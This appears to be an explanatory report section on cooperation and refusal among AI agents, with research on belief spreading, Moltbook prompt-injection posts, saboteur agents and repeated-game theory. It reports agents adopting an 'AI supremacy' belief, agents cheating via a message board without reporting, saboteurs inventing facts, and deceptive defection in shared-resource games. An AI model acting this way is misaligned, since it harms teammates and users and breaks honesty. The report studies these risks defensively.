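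A warning works best if it comes before the harmful message. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and had one try to spread a belief to the others. Some beliefs were harmless, such as devotion to whale conservation, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 took up AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

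In some runs of the same experiment, the first agent could message only one other agent, and only that agent could reach the remaining four. Beliefs spread much less often in these runs because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass them on. An agent that is the only link between a stranger and a team can therefore protect the team by refusing to forward a message, but no agent on a public forum is in that position.

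### Objections on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook sometimes warn one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. It used a list of words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to" to find posts that might prompt a reader to act, and classed 18.4% of posts this way. A second list, with words such as "unsafe" and "risky", identified comments that urged caution. Replies to action-prompting posts were more often cautionary than replies to other posts. Most replies to both kinds of post were neutral, and agents expressed agreement more often than caution across the whole sample.

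Word lists can misclassify posts and comments, since a post that contains "must" may be safe and a comment that contains "risky" may be about something else. The data also don't record whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning. At least 85% of the posts in the sample had no sampled comments, even if every comment was on a different post. The sample probably missed some comments, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found at least one on about 40% of Moltbook posts. Still, a reader who saw a risky instruction would usually have found no objection under it.

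*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, from the security company Zenity Labs, describes a test in which the company published posts linking to a harmless page that logged each visit. In earlier trials with GPT-5.2 and Claude models, agents largely ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or down-voted posts that looked like spam. Posts that told an interesting story were much more effective. On Moltbook itself, such posts drew visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries in less than a week.

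Each address may not correspond to exactly one agent, and opening a link is far from doing damage. But the test shows that agents that ignore crude attacks can still fall for subtler ones. Other agents also began publishing their own variations of the posts. An agent that recognised the campaign and kept quiet would have protected itself, but not the agents that opened the link or the readers of the copies.

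It is unwise to count on somebody speaking up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents in a swarm learned ways to cheat on a task from a message board. The foundation had no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the cheating. One possible reason is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents who could best see the problem were the least likely to object.

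### Saboteurs and endless conversations

A team can suffer badly if nobody challenges a hidden saboteur. In *Who's the Mole?*, teams of GPT-4o mini agents worked on six kinds of task, with 100 questions for each. Some teams were groups of equals who discussed the question and voted, while others had a coordinator or a hierarchy.

In teams of equals, accuracy on programming problems fell from 84% to 55% when one saboteur presented invented facts as common knowledge, and to 51% when it steered the team towards a different problem. Invented facts also lowered accuracy on short biographies from 70% to 45%. Accuracy fell less in teams with more structure. On programming problems, invented facts lowered accuracy by 11 points in teams with a coordinator and by 10 points in layered teams, compared with 29 points in teams of equals. In the structured teams, a validator checked the work, and a false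 claim didn't go straight to everyone.

Saboteurs that only dragged out the discussion did little harm to accuracy but wasted a lot of computing. Teams of equals processed 68% more text per general-knowledge question. Replying to such a saboteur gives it more to discuss, so silence or a limit on the number of rounds is the better response. Invented facts need an objection, because otherwise the other members will build on them.

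Two honest agents can waste resources in the same way. Shapira and colleagues asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The agents continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves, and by then they had started designing a system for coordinating with each other. Another agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop.

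An agent can also decide to be silent and then fail to stay silent. During an argument with a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash could not block incoming messages, and each one prompted its model to produce another answer. For an agent like this, the software around the model has to implement any policy of not replying.

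### The costs of a public warning

A warning is another message that every recipient has to read. If each of 256 agents recognised the same attack and warned all the others individually, they would send 65,280 messages. If one agent posted a warning in a shared channel instead, the other 255 would each have one message to read. Given how much the first two warnings achieved in Vaid's teams, a third or fourth would probably add little, so before posting, an agent could check whether others have already objected.

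Warnings can also give the offender the attention it wants, which weakens any deterrent effect of silence. An agent can avoid much of this by addressing the other readers instead of the sender. It should also avoid repeating the harmful content. Agents in the experiment by Huang and colleagues adopted a false answer after seeing it repeatedly, and a warning that quotes the answer repeats it again. The warnings in Vaid's experiments named the faulty test and the rule against cheating without repeating the cheat.

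False alarms are harder to prevent. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher convinced an agent named Ash of an invented emergency involving a named person and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes some recipients were asking about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was already suspended. A manipulator can therefore spread a false message by exploiting honest agents' readiness to warn others.

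Agreement between agents does not always make an alarm more reliable. Two agents, Doug and Mira, once received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both dismissed it as a trick, and each treated the other's judgement as support. They were right, but they had checked by asking the owner through the account that was supposedly compromised. If the email had been true, both would have made the same mistake. A second warning therefore deserves extra weight only if it rests on separate evidence.

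Automated detection can still miss saboteurs and flag honest agents. *Who's the Mole?* proposes a method that questions agents and looks for changes in their behaviour. In teams of equals, it caught 56% of the saboteurs that stalled. In the same test, 24% of the agents it flagged were honest, so an agent that publicly denounced every flagged agent would have accused them too.

These considerations fit into a rough calculation. Let *b* be the probability that the message really is harmful, *m* the number of agents that have yet to act on it, *d* the amount by which a warning lowers each one's chance of complying, and *L* the loss each time one complies. Let *k* be the cost of reading the warning and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile if

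*bmdL* > *mk* + (1 − *b*)*F*.

Suppose 20 agents have yet to act on a suspicious message. A warning would lower each one's chance of complying by 20 percentage points, complying with a harmful message costs an agent $10, and reading the warning costs each agent one cent. An agent that is 90% sure the message is harmful can expect a warning to prevent $36 of losses for 20 cents of reading, so the warning is worth sending unless a false alarm would cost more than $358. At 50% certainty, that limit drops to about $40.

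*F* depends on the warning's content. A false claim that a test contains an error does little harm, because any reader can check it. A false claim that a named agent is a fraud may drive away that agent's partners, and most readers have no way to check it. An agent that suspects fraud can instead report it privately to its principal or a moderator, provided that someone with the authority to investigate will read the report before the other agents act.

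## When does refusing to deal with defectors sustain cooperation?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can stop cooperating with a bad partner, as well as ignore or denounce it. Whether this threat keeps the partner honest depends on how much it expects to gain from later dealings. Game theorists study this question with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two agents review each other's code. A careful review takes effort, but it is worth more to the agent that receives it than it costs the agent that writes it. In each round, an agent either cooperates by reviewing carefully or defects by approving the code unread, without knowing what the other will do. Its points depend on both choices:

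| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (*T*), the reward for mutual cooperation (*R*), the punishment for mutual defection (*P*) and the sucker's payoff (*S*). An agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 2 points fewer than if both had cooperated. If the agents meet only once, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate.

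### The threat of permanent refusal

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance δ that the same two agents meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates with it afterwards. An agent that always cooperates can expect

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

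Cooperating pays at least as well if *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat of refusing to deal with defectors sustains cooperation if the probability that the agents meet again, δ, is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.8, cooperating earns an agent 15 points and defecting earns 9. When δ is 0.3, cooperating earns 4.3 points and defecting earns 5.4.

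The threat is believable because refusing a partner that will keep defecting earns an agent 1 point, while cooperating with it earns 0. But if the defector would have gone back to cooperating, both sides lose 2 points a round under permanent refusal. The calculation also assumes that no agent misjudges who defected.

Even a high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two agents that start by defecting can keep defecting indefinitely, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

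### Leaving and finding a new partner

In a marketplace, an agent that loses one partner can look for another. Let *x* be what a defector earns per round after its old partner refuses it. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *x*).

If the defector can earn 2 points a round elsewhere, δ has to be at least 0.67. If it can earn more than 3, no value of δ is high enough.

A defector's earnings elsewhere depend on how many new partners know it has defected. Suppose it meets a new partner each round, and a fraction *h* of them are uninformed and cooperate, while the rest refuse. It then averages 5*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 1 + 4*h* points per round, and the threshold for δ is 0.5/(1 − *h*). If a fifth of partners are uninformed, the threshold is 0.63. If more than half are uninformed, defecting against each new partner always earns more than cooperating.

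The same freedom to change partners means the injured agent loses less by refusing. In a fixed pair, its score falls from 3 points a round to 1, but if honest partners are available, it can earn 3 again in the next round.

Agents may also be able to stay out. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models this option with a public goods game. Participants choose whether to pay into a fund, which grows by some factor and is then shared equally among them, whether or not they paid. Players can instead stay out and take a small fixed income, which is worth more than joining a group where nobody pays but less than joining one where everybody does.

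Suppose a shared fund triples each contribution and splits the total equally among the group. In a group of five, a player gets back 60 cents of each dollar it contributes, so contributing loses money. In a group of two, it gets back $1.50, so contributing is profitable even if the other player contributes nothing. When defectors are common, players leave and groups shrink until cooperating is profitable. Cooperation then attracts players back, and groups grow until defecting is more profitable again.

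Staying out works even if players are anonymous and remember nothing, which makes it the least demanding form of refusal. But cooperation rises and falls in cycles, and over a full cycle players earn on average no more than the fixed income they would get by staying out.

### Cutting ties

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports a test of partner choice with 785 people recruited online, in groups of about 20. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design in detail. Each session began with a randomly chosen fifth of the possible links between players in place. In every round, each player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or paid nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

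Between rounds, the researchers picked some pairs of players at random, told one player in each pair what the other had just done, and let that player make or break the link. Cooperation declined over time when they picked no pairs or 10% of pairs, and held steady when they picked 30%.

The deterrence condition alone would not have predicted this. For a single pair, *T* = 100, *R* = 50 and *P* = 0, so the threshold is 0.5, well below the actual 0.8. Cooperation still declined among players with fixed neighbours, probably because each player had to treat all neighbours the same way. Breaking a link affects only the defector, but a player who punished a defector by no longer paying also punished every cooperative neighbour, and those neighbours then had a defector of their own to respond to.

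Players in the 10% condition had too few chances to drop defectors. Only one member of a selected pair got to decide, so a cooperator had a 5% chance per round of being able to drop a particular defector, compared with 15% in the faster condition. Over five rounds, the average length of these games, the chance of being able to do so at least once was 23% in the 10% condition and 56% in the faster one.

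Losing links also seems to have changed some defectors' behaviour. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others shunned them. Players did not lose links at random, so part of the difference may be due to which players lost them.

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) varied how quickly people could change their links across 90 networks with 1,529 participants, and found that cooperation was highest at intermediate speeds. At low speeds, people kept many links, including links to defectors. At very high speeds, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them, and people went back to punishing by defecting.

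At high speeds, refusing to deal with defectors requires some control over who comes in. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which people could move around a grid and played with whoever was next to them. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges tired of being cheated. An agent in an open forum is in a similar position if it can change channels but can't keep anyone out of the new one.

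### Voting a free-rider out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups expel members by vote. Sixteen students each received 10 experimental dollars per period for 15 periods. For every dollar contributed, each of the 16 received 20 cents. After each period but the last, players saw one another's contributions and could vote on whom to expel. Anyone whom at least half the group voted to expel moved permanently to a second group, where players received only 5 dollars per period.

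Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of players' money in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached almost 98% by period 12. Other students played the expulsion game twice, and in their second game every remaining member contributed everything in periods 10 to 13.

The groups needed to expel few players to achieve this, an average of 4.5 out of 16 in the first set of games and 1.25 in the students' second expulsion game. Votes that fell short of a majority worked as warnings, and players who received them tended to contribute more in the next period. Average earnings were higher than without expulsion, even counting the players who were expelled.

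The payoffs explain the effect. If all 16 players contribute everything, each earns 32 dollars per period. A player who contributes nothing earns 40, but risks being expelled and earning about 5 in every later period. The threat weakens as the end approaches. If players expect nobody to contribute in period 15, being expelled after period 14 lowers a player's earnings from 10 dollars to about 5, a smaller loss than the 8 gained by cheating. Defections did increase towards the end, and contributions collapsed in period 15, when nobody could be expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the constant threat kept players from learning to trust one another.

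Selfish players would not have voted to expel anyone, because a successful vote cost each person who cast it 25 cents, and most expelled players had been contributing something, on average just over $6, which was worth about $1.20 per period to each remaining member. People voted anyway, probably because free-riding annoyed them. An agent instructed to maximise its own earnings may not vote, so a group of such agents may need a fixed rule that expels free-riders automatically.

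### Gossip and exclusion

If partners change constantly, an agent may never again meet the one that defected against it. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) studied whether passing on information solves this problem. The 216 participants played in groups of four that changed every round. Each had 10 points per round to keep or put into a fund, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among the group.

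Everyone played six rounds of each of three versions. One was the plain game. In another, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In the third, the partners could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes, and anyone who received two or more votes sat out the round and earned nothing.

Contributions were lowest in the plain game, higher with gossip, and highest with gossip and exclusion. They fell from round to round in the first two versions but rose in the third. When everyone else contributes fully, a player gains 5 points by free-riding for a round and loses 20 by being excluded for one. People who returned from exclusion contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded, so a temporary penalty was enough to get most of them to cooperate.

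Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the experiment with five groups of 24 GPT-4o agents. Agents with a personality description and a prompt to think about their partners contributed more when gossip was possible, but adding exclusion did not increase contributions significantly further. It did when the researchers also prompted agents to find the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings. With a prompt about emotions, agents contributed less under exclusion than under gossip alone.

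This is weak evidence about how agents behave by default, because Cross and colleagues kept adding prompts until the results resembled human results. But it does suggest that the threat of exclusion has little effect on agents that don't consider later rounds. An open discussion before each round raised contributions by another 7%, so agents may also benefit from agreeing on what counts as defecting before they exclude anyone.

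### Four mechanisms compared

The broadest test with language models is that of Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, who told agents to maximise their own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player decides whether to trust another with an investment, and a price-setting game in which sellers gain by undercutting each other. Without any further mechanism, nearly all the models defected almost every time. The researchers then tried four ways to make cooperation worthwhile:

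- With repetition, agents faced the same partners again with a stated 80% chance of another round, and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, they met random new partners each round and saw those partners' recent actions. A fuller version also showed how the partners' own earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, they proposed and voted on a mediator that would play for anyone who delegated to it, according to a plan announced in advance.
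- With contracts, they proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did.

In the table, a score of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores are averages over the four games, with each model playing against all the others. A model can score above 100 if other players pay it under a contract.

| | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
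|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediation | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
| Contracts | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

In theory, all four mechanisms (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts) can sustain full cooperation. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the deterrence threshold was again 0.5, below the 0.8 chance of continuation. The results differed because repetition and reputation leave each agent to decide whom to refuse and when. A mediator can settle this in advance, for example by cooperating on everyone's behalf if all players delegate and defecting otherwise. Given the variation between games, the gap between the two reputation scores is too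 small to show that extra information did harm, and the gap between mediation and contracts is too small to show that either worked better.

Reputation did badly because the models didn't reward cooperation. They punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent has little reason to avoid a bad record if a good one brings no benefit, so refusing to deal with defectors deters them only if cooperators get better treatment.

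Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that scored well became more common. Average scores rose to 99 under repetition and to 100 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 with no mechanism. Reputation did not fit this simulation. Repetition worked very well once the models that played it poorly had largely disappeared, but in an open environment that may never happen. None of the mechanisms let an agent turn down a partner, so the experiment tested refusing to cooperate rather than refusing to deal. The rewiring experiments with people suggest that refusing to deal is more effective.

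### Agents that build credibility first

An agent can also behave well in order to cheat later. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents shared a resource such as a fishery for up to 12 rounds and talked before deciding how much to take in each round. One agent was uncooperative in one of six ways, including open greed, threats, and promises it did not intend to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans for this agent, picked one partly for being persuasive and hard to detect, and revised it after each round.

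With four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents, the resource lasted 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 6 rounds on average and survived to the end in only 20% of runs. In the same test with GPT-4.1-mini, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average and never survived to the end. These two models give the clearest comparison because cooperative teams of the other four models sometimes exhausted the resource even without an uncooperative agent. Open greed was among the quickest ways to exhaust it. Deception took longer, which gave the deceived agents more time to notice the problem, although they had less reason to look for one.

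The honest agents could object or change how much they took, but they could not exclude anyone, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested no defences. Retaliating in kind would have made matters worse. One of the six uncooperative behaviours in the study was a form of permanent punishment. In a sample plan, the agent takes no more than 8 units a round until another agent takes too many, then takes 40 in every remaining round. In a two-player game that would hurt mainly the offender, but in a shared fishery it ruins everyone, so a shared resource needs a way to cut off only the offender.

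Agents need a different precaution against a partner that cooperates until a large deal comes along and then cheats. Suppose two agents usually play for the points in the first table, with δ = 0.8, and one deal is *s* times the usual size. Defecting on that deal gains 2*s* points but loses 2 points in each later round, a total of 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8. Once *s* exceeds 4, even a partner with a perfect record gains by cheating. An agent can therefore limit its stake in any one deal according to how much future business the partner would lose by cheating, or split a large deal into instalments. Neither precaution works if the partner knows it is about to leave, because its own δ is then zero whatever the others believe.

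### Extortion

A player can exploit its partner without ever breaking off cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point, and an extortioner uses this result to make its own earnings above 1 a multiple of its partner's earnings above 1.

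To make that multiple three, the extortioner can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the partner defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points a round, and the partner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 1.91. Compared with the 1 point each gets when both defect, they gain 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the partner always defects, both soon get only that 1 point, so the partner does best by cooperating fully, even though the extortioner takes most of the benefit. An agent that looks at one round at a time would see the extortioner as friendly but a little unreliable.

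People don't give in to extortion so easily. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had participants play against either extortionate or generous computer strategies. The extortionate strategies earned more than each person they played, but less than the generous strategies did. People withheld some cooperation from the extortioners, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extortioners' more. In the example above, the extortioner loses three points for every point a partner gives up.

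Language models may be easier to extort. Tewolde and colleagues found that models in their games almost never cited a dislike of unequal outcomes as a reason for a decision, and an agent that cares only about its own points should accept 1.91 points a round rather than 1. Even without a sense of fairness, though, such an agent has reason to leave if another partner offers more than 1.91. An agent should therefore compare its average return from a partner with what others offer instead of judging each round separately.

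### What refusal needs from the environment

Refusing to deal with defectors sustains cooperation only if an agent can recognise a partner that cheated it before. If the seller that sent five of the purchasing agent's 100 lunch offers can trade under a new name whenever buyers refuse the old one, its new partners are always uninformed, so the fraction *h* is 1. No chance of future dealings is then high enough to sustain cooperation.

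Future dealings also have to be likely, but not necessarily with the same agent. A buyer's 10% chance of returning to a restaurant is far below the threshold of 0.5. But if buyers tell one another which sellers cheated, as the players did in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, the relevant chance is that the seller will need another customer who has heard about the cheating.

An agent that refuses to deal with defectors needs other partners or must be able to manage without one. A buyer with 95 honest offers loses almost nothing by rejecting a dishonest seller. A team that depends on one agent for its database cannot refuse to work with that agent for long, and if the agent's operator knows this, threatening to refuse will do little to deter defection.

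Finally, refusal works only if the defector loses something it wants. The agents that drained a shared pool of credits would not have cared if their colleagues stopped talking to them, so only a cap or losing access to the pool would have deterred them. Likewise, the accounts that minted tokens on Moltbook had nothing to lose except the ability to post.

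## How do mistaken refusals break cooperation among well-meaning agents?

So far, agents in the repeated games have always carried out their decisions and correctly seen what their partners did. Real agents make mistakes in both. If the delivery of a code review times out, or a spam filter deletes the review, the agent that asked for it may mistake the missing review for a refusal. If it then refuses in return, two agents that both want to cooperate end up punishing each other.

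Cooperation is especially fragile when agents respond to a single refusal by refusing permanently. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, two agents have only a 37% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a mistake, and the first mistake ends their cooperation for good.

### Retaliation between two tit-for-tat agents

A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, but those tournaments had no random errors. The table shows what happens if agent A defects by mistake in round 2, with the same points as before (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0).

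| Round | Agent A | Agent B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round until one of them makes another mistake. If that mistake turns an intended defection into cooperation, both go back to cooperating. If it turns an intended cooperation into defection, both defect and earn 1 point a round until a third mistake starts them alternating again.

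Mistakes end all three patterns equally quickly. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give way to alternation, while alternation gives way to each of them half the time. In the long run, the agents therefore spend half their rounds alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns, for an average of

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general formula for the average payoff, (*R* + *P* + *S* + *T*)/4. Two agents that choose every move by tossing a coin earn the same average. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise it, because quarrels start less often but last longer. Rarer mistakes do postpone the first quarrel. With a 1% error rate, it begins after about 50 rounds on average, so agents that meet only a few times may never have one.

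### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat is the same as tit-for-tat, except that the agent still cooperates with some probability *g* after its partner defects. A higher *g* ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but if it is too high, a partner can gain by defecting.

Suppose the partner defects in every round. It earns *T* when the agent forgives it and *P* when the agent doesn't, an average of *gT* + (1 − *g*)*P*. This is no better than the *R* it would earn by cooperating if

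*g* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

The partner could instead defect in every other round. Each defection gains it *T* − *R*. In the next round it cooperates, but the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the partner *R* − *S*. The pattern doesn't pay if *T* − *R* ≤ (1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*), or

*g* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

The highest safe rate has to satisfy both conditions:

*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

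(The encyclopedia prints the same formula but gives the result as 25%. One third is correct, and it is also the figure in Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*.)

The next table shows what an exploiter earns per round at different rates of forgiveness. Cooperating earns it 3.

| Share of defections forgiven | Defecting every round | Defecting every other round |
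|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 2/3 | 3.67 | 3.50 |

An agent that forgives two thirds of defections averages only 0.33 points against a constant defector. If two well-meaning agents with a 1% error rate forgive one third of defections, they earn about 2.97 points each and recover nearly everything that plain tit-for-tat loses.

The one-third rate assumes a very long relationship. If there is only an 80% chance of another round, retaliation is less of a threat, and the highest safe rate drops to one in six. Below a two-thirds chance of another round, even plain tit-for-tat doesn't deter a partner from defecting once and then cooperating again.

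The right amount of forgiveness also depends on the other agents present. Grim repeated a simulation by the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which 121 strategies competed and the successful ones became more common. Near-constant defectors spread first. A strategy close to tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated them by the 250th generation, and only then lost ground to strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly concludes that forgiving strategies fail where exploiters dominate or where cooperation is worth little.

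When Grim put the strategies on a grid where each played only its neighbours, the best rate of forgiveness rose to two thirds, probably because forgiving players in a cluster mostly meet one another. A team of known agents can therefore forgive more than an agent that deals with strangers.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

An agent that knows it made a mistake can end the cycle of retaliation by playing contrite tit-for-tat, which means accepting one retaliation without defecting in return. In the first table, A would cooperate in round 4 instead of copying B's defection, and both would cooperate from then on. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition works better once they have. An exploiter gains nothing extra from contrition, because the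 agent excuses only retaliation that it provoked.

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a related strategy in which an agent that defects by mistake defects once more, then cooperates while its partner is still retaliating. Two agents using this strategy are cooperating again three rounds after the mistake.

However, contrition doesn't help if one agent misreads what the other did. If B's spam filter deletes A's review, A believes it cooperated and B believes A didn't, so neither thinks it has anything to make up for.

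With win-stay, lose-shift, agents don't need to determine who was at fault. An agent repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In other words, it cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After A's mistake in round 2, both agents defect in round 3 because their moves differed, and both cooperate in round 4 because their moves matched. The same thing happens if A defects because it misread B's last move.

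But win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a constant defector, since an agent using it cooperates every other round. The defector then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, as much as it would earn by cooperating, while the agent averages 0.5. Wu and Axelrod found that the strategy was not robust.

It also depends on both agents moving at the same time. If they take turns, as agents that exchange messages usually do, one mistake starts an endless loop in which two of every three moves are defections. Plain tit-for-tat does worse, with both agents defecting on every move after a mistake. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns and sometimes err, every stable cooperative strategy that looks back only one round needs some randomness. Random forgiveness is therefore the better choice for agents that exchange messages.

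An agent could also try to work out whether a defection was an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, describe a program designed to do this. The program did best among the entries that did not collude in the noisy category of a 2005 competition.

### Four ways to judge a refusal

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice have to judge a partner by how it treated others. In the usual model, one agent (the donor) decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another (the recipient). Other agents observe the decision and rate the donor good or bad, then help only the agents they consider good. A norm is the rule they use to rate donors. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) defines four common norms as shown in the table.

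| Norm | Donor helps good recipient | Donor refuses good recipient | Donor helps bad recipient | Donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The norms differ only on how to judge donors that meet recipients with bad reputations. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, and so does anyone who then refuses to help that agent. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps. Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent can refuse a bad recipient without harming its own reputation, but under stern judging it also loses its good reputation if it helps one.

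A justified refusal looks justified only to observers who know the reason for it. Suppose four agents, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak, review one another's code and follow stern judging. Oak approves Elm's code unread. Birch sees this, but Cedar does not. When Oak later asks Birch for a review, Birch refuses.

Elm knows what Oak did and considers Birch good. Cedar still considers Oak good, so it thinks Birch refused a good agent and now considers Birch bad. When Birch asks Cedar for a review, Cedar refuses. Elm sees Cedar refuse Birch and concludes that Cedar is bad. Birch, Cedar and Elm have all followed the norm, but because Cedar missed one event, Cedar will no longer help Birch and Elm will no longer help Cedar.

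### Why disagreements accumulate

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, modelled a very large group that follows stern judging. Each act is visible to only some of the agents, and each observer misjudges what it sees with a small probability. In the long run, the chance that one agent considers another good is exactly 1/2. This holds for any rate of misjudgement above zero, and also without misjudgement if agents miss some of the acts.

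The reason is that stern judging has no way of repairing disagreements. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses. Let *d* be the share of agents about whom two observers disagree, and *e* the chance that exactly one of them misjudges an act. If both see every act, then after each agent has acted once more, the new share is

*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*,

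which stays the same only when *d* = 1/2. If each observer misjudges 1% of acts, *e* is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. Two observers that start in full agreement disagree about roughly 43% of agents once each agent has acted 50 times. Uchida and Sasaki's own simulation had 100 agents that each saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1%. All of them began with a good name, and opinions were in disorder after 5,000 acts, or about 50 per agent.

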